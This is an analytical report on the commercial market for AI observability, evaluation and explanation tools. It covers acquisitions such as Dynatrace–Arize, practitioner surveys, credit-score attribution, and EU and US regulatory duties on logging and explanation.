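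Growth in usage is better documented than growth in revenue. In October 2025 LangChain announced that customers were sending LangSmith twelve times as many traces each month as a year earlier, and that its two main free libraries had 90 million combined monthly downloads. Monthly downloads had reached 350 million by November 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *LangChain Raised $300M at a $3B Valuation* (2026). The two download figures may not cover the same libraries. If they do, downloads nearly quadrupled while the valuation grew by a factor of 2.4. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, let alone buyers, because automated systems download the same library repeatedly when building and testing software.

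LangSmith also does much more than record traces. *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a suite with which developers build agents, store successive versions, compare their output and restore an old version when an update goes wrong. LangChain's most striking customer result concerns deployment. LangChain says the business-software company Workday cut the time to release a new agent from five months to less than a day, but Workday is not a neutral source, because its venture arm had invested in LangChain the year before. Some of LangChain's revenue may also depend on hands-on help, since it employs 60 engineers and architects who work directly with customers.

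LangChain's chief executive, Harrison Chase, describes the product in terms of control. Dina quotes him as saying "the agent's behavior is the hard part to control". A buyer who wants control may or may not need an explanation of the model. The shop with the lamp can control refunds with a few lines of code, and LangSmith offers many more practical tools like that.

Venture investors can also pay a high price for a stake in a company that they think will probably fail. If LangChain's $3 billion valuation includes the new money, the investors received about 10% of the company for their $300 million. Suppose they thought there was a 20% chance that it would one day be worth $15 billion and an 80% chance that it would be worth nothing. Their stake would be worth $1.5 billion in the good case, and 20% of that is $300 million, so they would break even on average (ignoring the wait and any dilution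 from later share issues). Venture investors also often have the right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything, which makes a high valuation easier to accept.

### Why database and monitoring companies buy

Traces suit a company that already stores large amounts of machine-generated data. New spans arrive all day, nobody edits them afterwards, and most queries need only a few fields from millions of rows. ClickHouse's database stores each field in a separate column, so it can answer such queries without reading the other fields. The example shop produces 3 million spans a month, with about 28 GB of text. To find the average duration of a refund call, the database needs only the tool names and the durations, and 3 million durations at 8 bytes each take up 24 MB. A database that stores whole rows together may have to read far more to get the same answer.

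Langfuse was already a ClickHouse user before the sale and stored its traces in ClickHouse's database. The acquisition gave ClickHouse a product that brings more data into that database. Langfuse has stayed free for people who host it themselves, and keeping it free can still help ClickHouse if some of them later pay for a hosted database.

Monitoring companies have a similar interest. An agent that handles the lamp refund calls the order system, the policy search and the payment service, and each of these writes its own records. Constellation Research's *Dynatrace acquires Arize, accelerates AI observability efforts* (2026) reports that Dynatrace's chief executive, Rick McConnell, sees three ways AI adds to revenue, one of which is that customers use more of the existing platform. If he is right, Dynatrace gains when agents do more work, even if the customer never opens Arize.

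An acquirer can also sell the product to customers it already has. At Langfuse's prices, it would take about 7,500 customers the size of the example shop to bring in Arize's estimated $41 million, and finding that many is slow and expensive. Dynatrace has more than $2 billion a year in existing contracts. A 5% increase from AI observability would add about $103 million a year, two and a half times Arize's estimated contribution. Dynatrace could therefore reasonably pay more for Arize than an investor who expected the company to remain independent. The $915 million also partly reflects the value of Dynatrace's customer list, not only the demand Arize had found on its own.

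The purchase also gives Dynatrace access to Arize's following among AI engineers, who choose their own tools and often start with a free one. Dynatrace sells mainly to the teams that keep systems running. The deal was its third acquisition of 2026. In January it bought DevCycle, whose software lets developers switch individual features of a program on and off. That purchase also brought Dynatrace closer to the people who write software.

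Other companies in these industries have taken small stakes instead. NAND Research lists Datadog among the investors in the $70 million that Arize raised in February 2025. The venture arms of Datadog and the data company Databricks invested in LangChain that autumn, and the database company MongoDB joined LangChain's latest round. Datadog owned parts of two competitors while it built its own product, and then a direct rival bought one of them. Small stakes are a cheap way to keep watch on a market, and they don't require much confidence in any one company.

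### What model developers bought

Anthropic and OpenAI have also acquired staff or products from tool companies, for different purposes. In August 2025 Anthropic hired the founders and most of the team of Humanloop, which helped developers manage prompts and run evaluations. Anthropic did not take over the product, which closed the following month, so Humanloop's customers had to find another supplier.

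OpenAI agreed in December 2025 to buy Neptune, whose software tracks the training of large models. Press reports put the price below $400 million in stock. OpenAI already used the software and planned to build it into its own training systems, and Neptune wound down its service to other customers.

Neptune's product comes closer to model internals than any other in these deals. Neptune advertised that it could log thousands of measurements for each layer of a model during training, including statistics about its activations. Engineers use these measurements to notice when a training run is going wrong, for instance when values in one layer grow out of control. They can then stop the run, go back to a saved copy and lower the learning rate. This kind of monitoring uses data from inside the model but does not explain how the model produces a particular behaviour, so the purchase is evidence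 that OpenAI would pay for better monitoring tools, but only weak evidence that it would pay for interpretability.

OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo in March 2026 for the product itself. Promptfoo makes open-source software that tests an AI application with hostile inputs to find weaknesses before release. OpenAI planned to include the software in Frontier, its platform for companies that run agents, and to keep the free version available. The tests don't need access to the model's internals, so they work on any model, and OpenAI can offer them to customers without revealing anything about its own models.

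Anthropic and OpenAI employ interpretability researchers who have full access to the models, and the companies may prefer to do that work themselves. These purchases therefore don't show that model developers have little interest in internals. OpenAI's talks with Goodfire suggest that it was at least willing to consider buying some interpretability work from outside.

### Whether separate companies can last

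Larger companies now own three of the five specialists in the table, while LangChain and Braintrust are still independent. The table makes the industry look more successful than it is because it leaves out small vendors that closed or sold for very little, which don't make the news.

Arize's investors put in $70 million in February 2025 and received an offer of $915 million for the company 18 months later, so a sale is not necessarily a sign of weakness. But a founder who expected to build a large, profitable business alone would have less reason to accept. Building one is difficult partly because customers can switch easily and Langfuse gives away the basic product. A monitoring company that already has a contract with the customer can also add AI traces to the bill at a low price.

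Model developers also put pressure on observability companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft all offer their own software for running agents, and Nexithon Technologies questions whether LangSmith can keep charging for something that may become a feature of those products. The usual reply is that customers want a neutral supplier. A company choosing between an OpenAI model and a competitor's may not want OpenAI to own the testing tool. LangSmith works with any model, and Chase argues that companies should be free to choose the best one for each purpose. Customers of Humanloop and Neptune also learned that a tool can disappear when a model developer takes an interest in it.

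Neutrality helps independent vendors compete with model developers, but it gives them little advantage over Datadog, Dynatrace or ClickHouse, which don't sell leading models either. To compete with those companies, an independent vendor needs to offer something they lack. LangChain sells tools for the whole process of building, running and repairing agents, and plans to grow from 435 to 850 staff by the end of 2027. At an assumed $250,000 per person, its staff would cost more than $210 million a year, which few companies could cover by selling trace storage. Braintrust relies more on evaluation, because customers are less likely to leave a tool after writing test cases and checking judges in it than after only storing logs there. Companies that only record what applications do will probably find it hard to stay independent.

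### Half a billion dollars or ten billion

Estimates of the whole market differ by more than the prices of individual companies. One estimate is about $550 million now. Dynatrace's announcement projects, without naming a source, that AI observability will exceed $10 billion by 2030. If both figures measured the same thing, spending would have to grow about 18-fold in four years, slightly more than doubling every year.

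They probably measure different things. Dynatrace describes AI observability as covering everything from experiments before release to the behaviour of agents in use, and connecting this with application performance, graphics processors, infrastructure and business processes. NAND Research reports that McConnell places the $10 billion on top of an existing observability market of about $80 billion. With a definition this wide, an analyst has to decide how much of a monitoring bill to count as AI. If a shop adds an agent to a website that Datadog already monitors, the analyst could count the model calls, the agent's share of the servers or the entire contract.

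The example shop's budget shows how much depends on that choice. The first three amounts below come from Langfuse's prices and the assumed cost of a judge model. The $1,500 a month for server monitoring is an invented figure.

| What the estimate includes | Shop's monthly spending |
|---|---|
| Recording 500,000 requests | $446 |
| The above, plus scores for 10% of requests | $457 |
| The above, plus fees for the judge model | $707 |
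| The above, plus monitoring of the servers the agent uses | $2,207 |

The widest definition gives a market almost five times as large as the narrowest, even though the shop's purchases are the same. If the $550 million and $10 billion estimates differed by the same factor because of their definitions, the remaining gap would be about 3.7-fold, and spending would need to grow by about 38% a year instead of doubling. That growth rate is much easier to believe, given that LangSmith's trace volume rose twelvefold in one year. But falling prices per trace could offset much of the increase in volume, and Dynatrace had a strong reason to choose a wide definition because it had just agreed to spend $915 million in this market.

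## What practitioners say they need

In surveys and interviews, mostly from 2025 and 2026, people who build and run AI applications say they want records, quality scores and help finding the faulty part of an application. Hardly any of them mention a model's internals, but almost nobody asked about them.

### Records, quality and the 32% figure

Vendors and journalists most often quote numbers from LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a public survey that received 1,340 responses between 18 November and 2 December 2025. It came out as 2026 began, so it is easy to mistake for a 2026 survey. LangChain does not seem to have published a newer one.

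In the survey, 89% of organisations had some form of observability for their agents, and 62% had tracing detailed enough to inspect individual steps. Among the 57% of respondents with agents in production, 71.5% had detailed tracing, which implies a rate of about 49% among the rest. Companies may add tracing once they have real users, or better-equipped companies may reach production sooner.

LangChain contrasts the 89% of organisations that keep records with the 52% that run evaluations, but this exaggerates the difference because the 52% covers only offline evaluations. In response to another question, 29.5% said they did no evaluation at all, so about 70% did some kind. Keeping records is still more common than evaluation, but by about 19 percentage points rather than 37.

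This LangChain survey is the source of the claim, often repeated in articles about agents, that 32% of companies name quality as the top barrier to production. LangChain writes in its key findings that 32% cited quality as "a top barrier", but in the main text that a third of respondents called it their primary blocker. The second version is stronger, since a company can have several top barriers but only one primary one. Slow responses came next, at 20%, except in companies with more than 2,000 employees, where security came second at 25%.

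"Quality" here includes accuracy, relevance, consistency, tone and compliance with company policy, so the shop in the lamp example would choose it. But poor quality is a symptom, and a reader can't tell from this answer whether the shop wants better traces, a better judge or an account of what happened inside the model.

The venture firm Amplify Partners found similar results in its 2026 annual survey, which it ran with the software companies Notion and Vercel. Yaron (2026) presented the 1,048 responses in *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*. Of the respondents, 96% had some problem with their tools, most often with evaluation. In production, they monitored quality first and cost second. Amplify Partners' *the 2026 ai engineering report* (2026) found that 61% named hallucinations as the main way agents fail or frustrate them. In the firm's 2025 survey, 60% monitored their systems with standard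 observability. Just over half used offline evaluation, close to LangChain's figure for that method.

### Which part to change

Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, mostly closed ones (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). They asked open-ended questions about how the interviewees evaluate their products, what gets in the way and which tools they use. Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements.

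One interviewee, facing a long list of settings, asked, "Which dials do I change?" The settings include the wording of the instructions, the choice of model, the document search and the randomness of the answers. Another interviewee described needing a separate set of tests just to work out which of six components had caused a failure. A third kept asking colleagues what they would do if the product scored 0.5 for groundedness, a measure of how closely its answers follow the retrieved documents. The best answer any of them gave was that they would watch for trends.

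These practitioners raised the matter themselves, and they want to know which component of their application failed. In the paper's account of the problem, nobody asks to look inside the model. That may be because they have never heard of a product that does so, or because users of closed models could do little with the result. Most of Amplify's respondents just update their prompts when they want a model to behave differently.

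Researchers who study agent debugging write about understanding in the same way. In *AgentStepper*, Hutter and Pradel (2026) argue that current techniques reveal too little of what happens between a task and its result, meaning the model calls, tool calls and code changes, all of which belong in a trace. Their debugger displays a coding agent's run as a conversation among the model, the agent program and the tools, and lets the developer intervene. In a test with 12 participants, it helped them interpret the runs better.

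Many teams avoid the need for a diagnosis by limiting what the agent may do. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025, and focuses on the 86 survey responses about systems in use or in a pilot. Among those systems with a reported limit, 68% had agents that took fewer than ten steps before a person intervened. Some of the interviewed teams let agents read data but not change it. The interviewees also preferred "controllable and interpretable" ways of writing prompts. Here "interpretable" means that a colleague can read and edit the instructions, not that anyone can interpret the model's activations.

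### What the questions allowed people to say

Pan and colleagues asked respondents to sort five categories "from most to least important for ongoing development and production deployment." One category, "Transparency and Governance", combined explainability and interpretability with fairness and accountability. A note for respondents explained explainability and interpretability as making decisions understandable to humans.

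Only 29 people with deployed systems answered, because the question came in an optional part at the end. Core technical performance, which included reliability, came first for eleven (38%), and transparency and governance came first for one (3%). With so few answers, the true share for transparency and governance could be as high as 18%, even if the sample were random. The paper presents the result as a ranking of challenges, but respondents ranked importance.

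The larger problem is that the list mixes goals with means. An engineer who wants to know why a model ignores the returns rule, in order to fix it, would rank reliability first and explainability lower, as would a colleague with no interest in the mechanism. The ranking shows that few teams value explanations above working software, but it doesn't show how many would use findings about a model's internals to make the software work.

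Amplify's question about choosing a model is more revealing, although it doesn't mention internals. Only 5% of respondents listed whether a model is open or closed among their top three considerations. People who badly wanted to read activations would have a reason to choose an open model, but even some of the 5% probably had other reasons, such as keeping data on their own machines.

Lack of access explains only part of this indifference. In the same survey, 94% of respondents used closed models, but 45% used open-weight models, whose internals can be inspected. Open-weight models were less common in Pan and colleagues' interviews, where 17 of the 20 teams used closed models.

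### Explanations for other people

Interviewees' answers about explainability sound less like demand for interpretability once they describe what they would do with an explanation. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 finance professionals between April and November 2025 and asked them to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed. The interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as requirements for any system. Ease of understanding determined whether staff would use a system and could defend its decisions.

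The study defines ease of understanding as being able to grasp, from simple, non-technical explanations, why a model produced an output. One interviewee gave "no, because your balance is too low" as an example of an explanation for an end user. Another had shown colleagues charts made with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a result. The colleagues couldn't read the charts, so the interviewee rewrote the findings in terms they already knew.

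Specialists in explanation methods have similar motives. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 of them, from companies and universities, held between December 2023 and September 2024. Thirteen said they used these methods to justify a model's output, for example to win users' trust or comply with regulations. Some also wanted to debug the model. All 15 used methods, such as SHAP or LIME, that change the input and measure how the output changes. Six also used gradient-based methods, which need access to the model's weights but still show only which input words mattered.

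Eleven of the 15 interviewees found their methods insufficient, and a common complaint was that they had no good way to check whether an explanation was right. This shows some unmet demand, but Dhaini and colleagues recruited only people with experience in the field, who are the most likely to have it. Companies still use such tools despite the dissatisfaction. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a research review, found that practitioners increasingly adapt SHAP and LIME to suit their own audiences.

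Of the four things practitioners want, an explanation for a customer or an auditor is the closest to a record. If the lamp's buyer appeals a correct refusal, the shop needs to show the returns rule and the delivery date, and both are in the trace.

| Study | Sample and date | Question or topic | Main want | Could respondents ask for internals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 1,340 responses, Nov–Dec 2025 | Barriers to production, tools in use | Record, quality score | LangChain reports no such answer |
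| Yaron | 1,048 responses, 2026 | Problems with tools, choice of model | Quality score | Only by caring whether a model is open |
| Pan and colleagues | 29 responses, Jul–Oct 2025 | Ranking of five priorities | Reliable performance | Only together with fairness and accountability |
| van der Maden and colleagues | 19 interviews, Feb–May 2025 | Open questions on evaluation | Cause in the application | Yes, in their own words |
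| Evite and colleagues | 20 interviews, Apr–Nov 2025 | Ranking of five priorities | Accuracy, reasons to show others | Only as ease of understanding |
| Dhaini and colleagues | 15 interviews, Dec 2023–Sept 2024 | Open questions on explanation methods | Reasons to show others, some debugging | Yes, in their own words |

A person can sincerely want explanations in general and buy only traces. Suppose the manager of the shop's agent rates explainability "very important" in a survey because customers complain about refunds and she wants to know why the agent grants them. Her tool budget of $500 a month covers Langfuse's charges for the shop's traffic but not a diagnosis of the model. With traces and evaluations, she can find the causes of most of the shop's losses and get most of the explanation she had in mind.

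What people want from a tool can also change once they have tried a method that reads a model's internals. In *PatchLens* (2026), 13 scholars from one discipline, none of them experts in interpretability, used logit lens on an open-weight model. This technique shows which word the model would choose if it stopped at an intermediate layer. When the researchers asked what they would want in a tool, several participants described, without prompting, a way to test whether the model uses the information that logit lens reveals. But several could not judge the results, and some trusted the technique because they trusted the people teaching it. The study shows that outsiders can become interested in internals. Whether companies would pay for such tools remains untested, because the participants had research questions and no product to repair.

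### Gartner's two forecasts

The research firm Gartner (2026) predicted on 30 March that by 2028 the growing importance of explainable AI would drive investment in observability for language models to "50% of GenAI deployments, up from 15% today". The announcement includes no survey or calculation to support either number, so even the 15% is best treated as an estimate.

Gartner's prediction is not specifically about interpretability, because it uses a broad definition of explainable AI. The definition covers capabilities that describe a model, show its strengths and weaknesses, predict its likely behaviour and identify biases. For important uses, Gartner advises companies to require "XAI tracing", which documents the model's reasoning steps and the source data behind each output. An observability platform can store both, and the reasoning steps would normally be the model's own description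 of how it reached the output.

On 12 May, Gartner (2026) made another forecast, that 40% of organisations deploying AI would use dedicated AI observability tools by 2028, and referred clients to the same underlying report. The May figure counts organisations rather than deployments, so a company that runs ten AI applications and monitors one of them counts fully towards it but contributes only one deployment in ten to the March figure.

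The same distinction helps explain the gap between Gartner's 15% and LangChain's 89%. LangChain counted organisations with any form of observability, and its respondents were mainly people already interested in agents. Gartner counted deployments backed by investment. Neither figure measures how many companies pay for a platform.

### Who answered, and who pays

Vendors recruit survey respondents from their own followers. LangChain's sample was 63% technology companies, and 49% of respondents worked in organisations with fewer than 100 people. If half of all respondents were LangSmith users, who have observability by definition, the share with observability among the rest would be 78% rather than 89%. The share of LangSmith users in the sample is unknown.

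Vendors' surveys also tend to find that companies need what the vendor sells. In LangChain's *State of AI Agents*, an earlier survey, tracing and observability topped the list of essential controls. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), from a company that sells tools for checking AI output, found that 63% of enterprises planned to improve observability and evaluation within a year. *AI in Production* (2026), from Inngest, which sells software that runs and records multi-step jobs, drew on responses from 130 engineers. Inngest's *2026 durable execution benchmark report* (2026) concluded that teams were three times as likely to be confident if they combined evaluations, fast diagnosis and job-running software with built-in observability. This may be because confident teams are better funded and buy more tools of every kind.

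Anthropic, which sells models, got different answers in *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* (2026), which covers more than 500 technical leaders. Their main challenges were integration (46%), data quality (42%) and managing change (39%), all of which are problems in the customer's organisation rather than in the model.

Academic samples are skewed in their own ways. Pan and colleagues recruited participants partly through events at Berkeley, where several of the researchers work. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) began with interviews with five Microsoft developers about the debugging features they wanted. All five had used AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and two were core contributors to it.

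The respondent's job matters too, because engineers often answer survey questions about budgets that someone else controls. Grafana Labs, a monitoring company, collected 1,363 responses from 76 countries between October 2025 and January 2026. In its report *AI in observability in 2026* (2026), 27% of engineering directors but only 10% of platform team members said AI capabilities were important in choosing observability tools. The question was about AI features in the tools rather than the monitoring of AI, but the gap shows how much managers and their staff can differ over the same purchase.

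Managers also worry more about regulatory compliance than practitioners do. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT leaders in May and June 2025, and over 70% put it among their top three challenges in rolling out AI assistants. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 17% of practitioners ranked compliance and user trust first. Part of the gap arises because the Gartner figure counts top-three answers and the other counts only first-place rankings. Still, companies might use compliance budgets to pay for explanations that their engineers don't ask for.

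Respondents can say they want a tool without having to pay for it, and even a pressing need may not lead to a purchase. In Amplify's survey, 61% had built their own software for managing prompts, and companies also tended to keep evaluation in-house. Those who built their own tools showed little interest in buying. None of these surveys attached prices to the answers. A better test of demand for interpretability would describe the lamp refund, state that traces and reruns had not explained it, and offer a choice between a $10,000 diagnosis of the model and a few lines of code that block late refunds.

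## Earlier explanation software and legally required records

From about 2018, several start-ups sold software that they said could explain the decisions of conventional machine-learning models, such as those that score loan applications. They expected demand especially from lenders, because the law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. These start-ups' history is the best available evidence of how well explanations sell, though their software offered a simpler kind of explanation than interpretability tools do.

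### Dividing up a credit score

Much of this software relied on feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the model's output. ("Feature" here has its older meaning of an input, such as income, not a pattern in activations.) Suppose a lender refuses anyone who scores below 640. Its model gives 700 to a reference applicant with no missed payments and little debt, and 600 to a real applicant with three missed payments and a lot of debt. To divide the 100-point difference, the software also scores two imaginary applicants who each have only one of these problems:

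| Missed payments | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | 700 |
| Three | Low | 660 |
| None | High | 670 |
| Three | High | 600 |

If the software starts from the reference applicant and adds the missed payments first, they lower the score by 40 points and the debt then lowers it by another 60. In the reverse order, the debt lowers it by 30 and the missed payments by 70. SHAP averages over the possible orders, which gives −55 for the missed payments and −45 for the debt. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations to score, so in practice the software samples the combinations or uses shortcuts.

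The result depends on the reference applicant. If that person had also missed three payments, the difference would be only 60 points, all of it attributed to the debt.

Lenders could use these shares to write refusal letters, in this case citing the missed payments first and the debt second. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to give specific reasons to applicants they turn down, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) explains. The reasons also have to be accurate. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) warned lenders that use AI against simply ticking the nearest reason on the agency's sample form.

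Attribution doesn't explain how a model works inside. *Deep Model Explainability*, a text on credit scoring, says a good attribution method must give identical results for two networks that compute the same function, however different their internals are. A lender that bought attribution software was therefore paying to learn which inputs mattered, and its purchase is only indirect evidence of demand for findings about internals.

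### Three companies that sold explanations

Fiddler focused most clearly on explanation. Krishna Gade, a former Facebook engineer, and Amit Paka founded it in October 2018. A year later, when it raised $10.2 million, Fiddler called its product an "Explainable AI Engine" and wrote that many large companies avoided using AI because they could not explain its decisions. In its main example, a bank's model refuses a higher credit limit to a customer over 65, and the software shows that the training data covered only people aged 20 to 60. Fiddler mentioned US credit law and the bank regulators' guidance on models in the same passage.

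Monitoring soon became more prominent. *Why investors are backing this former Facebook manager's ‘explainable A.I.’ startup* (Vanian, 2021) reported that Fiddler had raised another $32 million. Although the headline refers to explainable AI, the article introduces Fiddler as a maker of tools that help engineers monitor machine-learning systems. In a review of 2021, Fiddler said its most significant step was a platform that combined monitoring with explanation and bias detection.

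Fiddler raised $30 million in January 2026, bringing its total funding to $100 million. By then it described explanation as the first stage of its history. The second was monitoring for drift, or changes over time in the data a model receives, which Fiddler said was needed because a model that users could explain on Monday might behave differently by Friday. The third is a "control plane" that checks what agents do as they run and can block unsafe tool calls. In April, Fiddler announced that it had bought Lumeus to extend the control plane to coding agents.

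Fiddler still sells explanations, but as an extra. In November 2025, Fiddler's *Pricing plans* listed them as a separate unit of sale and seemed to include the explanation methods only in the most expensive plan. AWS Marketplace's *Fiddler for SageMaker Partner AI Apps* lists a version that monitors five models for $2,500 a month and excludes explainability. For customers with language models, Fiddler's add-on scores problems such as hallucination and toxicity. Toolradar's *Fiddler AI Pricing 2026* (2026) lists a plan at $0.002 per trace, which would cost the example shop $1,000 a month for its 500,000 requests. LangSmith also charges per trace.

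Arthur started with monitoring. Glover (2019), in *AI Monitoring Platform Arthur Launches With $3.3M in Seed Funding*, described a product that tracks how well models perform once they are in use. An early presentation by Arthur named performance, explainability and bias detection as three pillars. When the company raised $42 million in 2022, TechCrunch listed explainability among the services it had added since its launch. Arthur's review of 2025 does not use the word. It covers evaluations, policy enforcement and software that finds and catalogues a company's agents. Arthur's *Discover and Govern AI Agents Across Your Organization* advertised the same features in June 2026.

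Arthur's language-model business may be small. It reported monitoring more than 1 billion tokens in 2025, while the example shop uses 2.5 billion a month.

TruEra's founders had the strongest research background in explanation. Two of them, Anupam Datta and Shayak Sen, had published an attribution method before they and William Uppington started the company in 2019. In May 2024 they sold its platform to Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data. By then TruEra listed explainability after monitoring and root-cause analysis, and had added evaluation for language models. Snowflake said it wanted to address bias, hallucinations and toxicity. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), TruEra had raised about $43 million and the sale price was undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether its investors made money.

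All three products are still on the market. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), a November survey of 46 vendors and products, includes Fiddler and Arthur under their own names and TruEra under Snowflake's. But explanation is no longer Fiddler's main product and was not Arthur's at launch. TruEra sold it as one part of a larger platform.

### Weak demand or the wrong method

Customers may never have wanted explanations enough to support a company, or they may have wanted them but found that attribution was no longer useful once they moved to language models.

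Fiddler had folded explanation into a monitoring platform by the end of 2021, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Its edition on Amazon's marketplace, which is for conventional models, does not include explanation. Both facts suggest that explanation stopped being Fiddler's main product at least partly because demand was weak, and not solely because of language models.

Interest in explainability was high. insideHPC's *New Survey of Data Science Pros Finds that AI Explainability is their Top Concern* (2020) reports that the venture firm Wing asked 320 senior data scientists about their challenges with models. Explainability came first at 46%, ahead of data labelling at 29%. Arize's *The Industry Is Ready For ML Observability At Scale* (2022) found that technical executives and data scientists rated explainability highly, while the engineers who deployed and maintained models cared more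 about monitoring and troubleshooting. Arize sold monitoring and so stood to benefit from this finding, but Fiddler, which had more reason to favour explainability, also moved toward monitoring.

Explanations are also hard to sell alone because people use them only occasionally. A lender's staff look at one when an applicant complains or a model seems wrong, whereas monitoring runs all day and vendors can charge more for it as traffic grows. SHAP is also free software. Customers may therefore value explanations but see no reason to pay much for them, which makes commercial demand weak.

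Language models made this kind of attribution harder to use. Fiddler's documentation shows how much each word in a text contributes to the output of a sentiment classifier, which gives the text a single score. In the lamp trace, the model read 2,400 tokens and wrote 40 to request the refund. Attributing every output token to every input token would produce 96,000 numbers, and the shop's staff could do little with them.

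A coarser version is practical if the shop uses the refund rate as the score and divides the input into five blocks, such as the returns rule, the delivery date and the customer's repeated requests. Running each of the 32 combinations of blocks 20 times would take 640 model calls and about 1.6 million tokens, for less than $2 at $1 per million. The shop might learn that the repeated requests add 30 percentage points to the refund rate. This also works on closed models. But it is only a more systematic way of rerunning a conversation with one change, which the shop can already do with ordinary evaluation tools, so a vendor would struggle to build a separate product on it.

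Attribution's trouble with language models may have prevented a recovery, but explanation had already lost its leading place.

### The AI Act's duties

A law could create demand that customers would not create on their own. The EU's AI Act (2024) sets duties for the providers of high-risk AI systems and for deployers, the organisations that use them. High-risk uses include judging a person's creditworthiness and screening job applicants. The shop's refund agent would not normally count as high-risk.

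| Article | Duty | Can a trace meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record relevant events automatically throughout its life | Yes, if it covers those events |
| 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months | Yes, with long enough storage |
| 13 | Providers must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly | Only in part |
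| 86 | Deployers must explain certain decisions to the people affected | Only in part |

Six months is at least 181 days. Among LangSmith, Langfuse, Braintrust and Datadog, only Langfuse lists a retention option that long, and the longest options from LangSmith and Braintrust are one day too short. To keep traces for six months, customers of the other three would have to export them or negotiate a special contract. Vendors that expected many sales from Article 19 would probably have added the day or two.

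Article 13 is mainly about instructions for use. The provider has to describe the system, including its purpose, accuracy and known limits, and, where applicable, supply information that helps deployers interpret its output. The provider has to write these instructions before the system goes into use, and a trace of one request can't replace them. For a credit model, the instructions might state what a score of 600 means and for which applicants the scores are less reliable, and behavioural tests can supply both pieces of information.

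Article 86 comes closest to requiring an explanation of the model. It covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If a language model recommends refusing a loan, the trace contains the applicant's data, the recommendation and any change an employee made. This shows the system's role, but not which facts led to the refusal.

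A lender could fill that gap without examining the model's internals. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a related right under EU data-protection law, the Court of Justice ruled that a complex mathematical formula was not an adequate explanation by itself. It suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A lender can find this out by rerunning the model with a lower debt or fewer missed payments. If courts read Article 86 the same way, even the Act's strongest duty to explain would create demand for attribution and reruns, but not for probes or sparse autoencoders.

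### The postponement

None of the high-risk duties applies yet, so their effect on demand is untested. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

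The delay should have hurt any vendors that were counting on the earlier dates. Dynatrace agreed to buy Arize 17 days after the amendment took effect, and LangChain raised its latest round in November. The European Commission had proposed a delay in late 2025, so the buyers and investors had time to allow for it, and nobody knows what they would have paid without it. But the prices make it unlikely that either company's prospects depended on a deadline in August 2026.

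In its January announcement, Fiddler cited the Act's rules on logging, traceability and monitoring as a reason to buy its control plane "regardless of evolving timelines". Fiddler evidently thought customers had noticed the uncertainty about timing. The company began with explanation software but now uses the Act to sell records and controls. It published no figures on sales won or lost because of the Act.

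### US rules since 2025

American regulators have withdrawn or narrowed several of the documents that supported the case for explanation software. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. The agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, but the duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which the withdrawal did not change.

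Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes an amendment that took effect on 21 July 2026. The amendment narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, restricts special credit programmes and removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking policy could count as discrimination because of its results. None of these changes concerns refusal letters, but removing the effects test may reduce lenders' need for the bias detection that Fiddler and Arthur sold alongside explanations.

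*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a new "Circular 2026-03" with much the same message as the withdrawn circular. The similar number and content suggest a possible mix-up, so a lender would do better to rely on the regulation.

Banks also follow guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from faulty or misused models. The 2011 version, SR 11-7, was part of Fiddler's original pitch. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions "interpretability measures" once, as one way to check that a model's design is sound. A bank can also compare the model with other models, so it can comply without buying an explanation tool. For models from outside vendors, a bank should seek to understand the design and monitor the results, even if it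 doesn't receive the underlying code or data.

The new guidance puts little pressure on buyers. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, for which it tells banks to let their own risk management determine the controls. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announces plans to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents, so more specific guidance may follow.

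### Voluntary and compulsory demand

Demand for records looks mostly voluntary. Most organisations in LangChain's 2025 survey had observability for their agents, even though the AI Act's logging duties were not yet in force. Some may have been preparing for the Act or meeting customers' security requirements, but most of them probably had the same practical reason as the shop with the lamp.

Banks are a harder test because they buy for several reasons at once. In September 2026, five months after regulators left agents out of their guidance, Arize's *AI governance in banking* (2026) still offered banks a record of agents' actions and a way to review changes. Arize must have thought that banks would pay for these without a specific rule, or that banks expected one soon.

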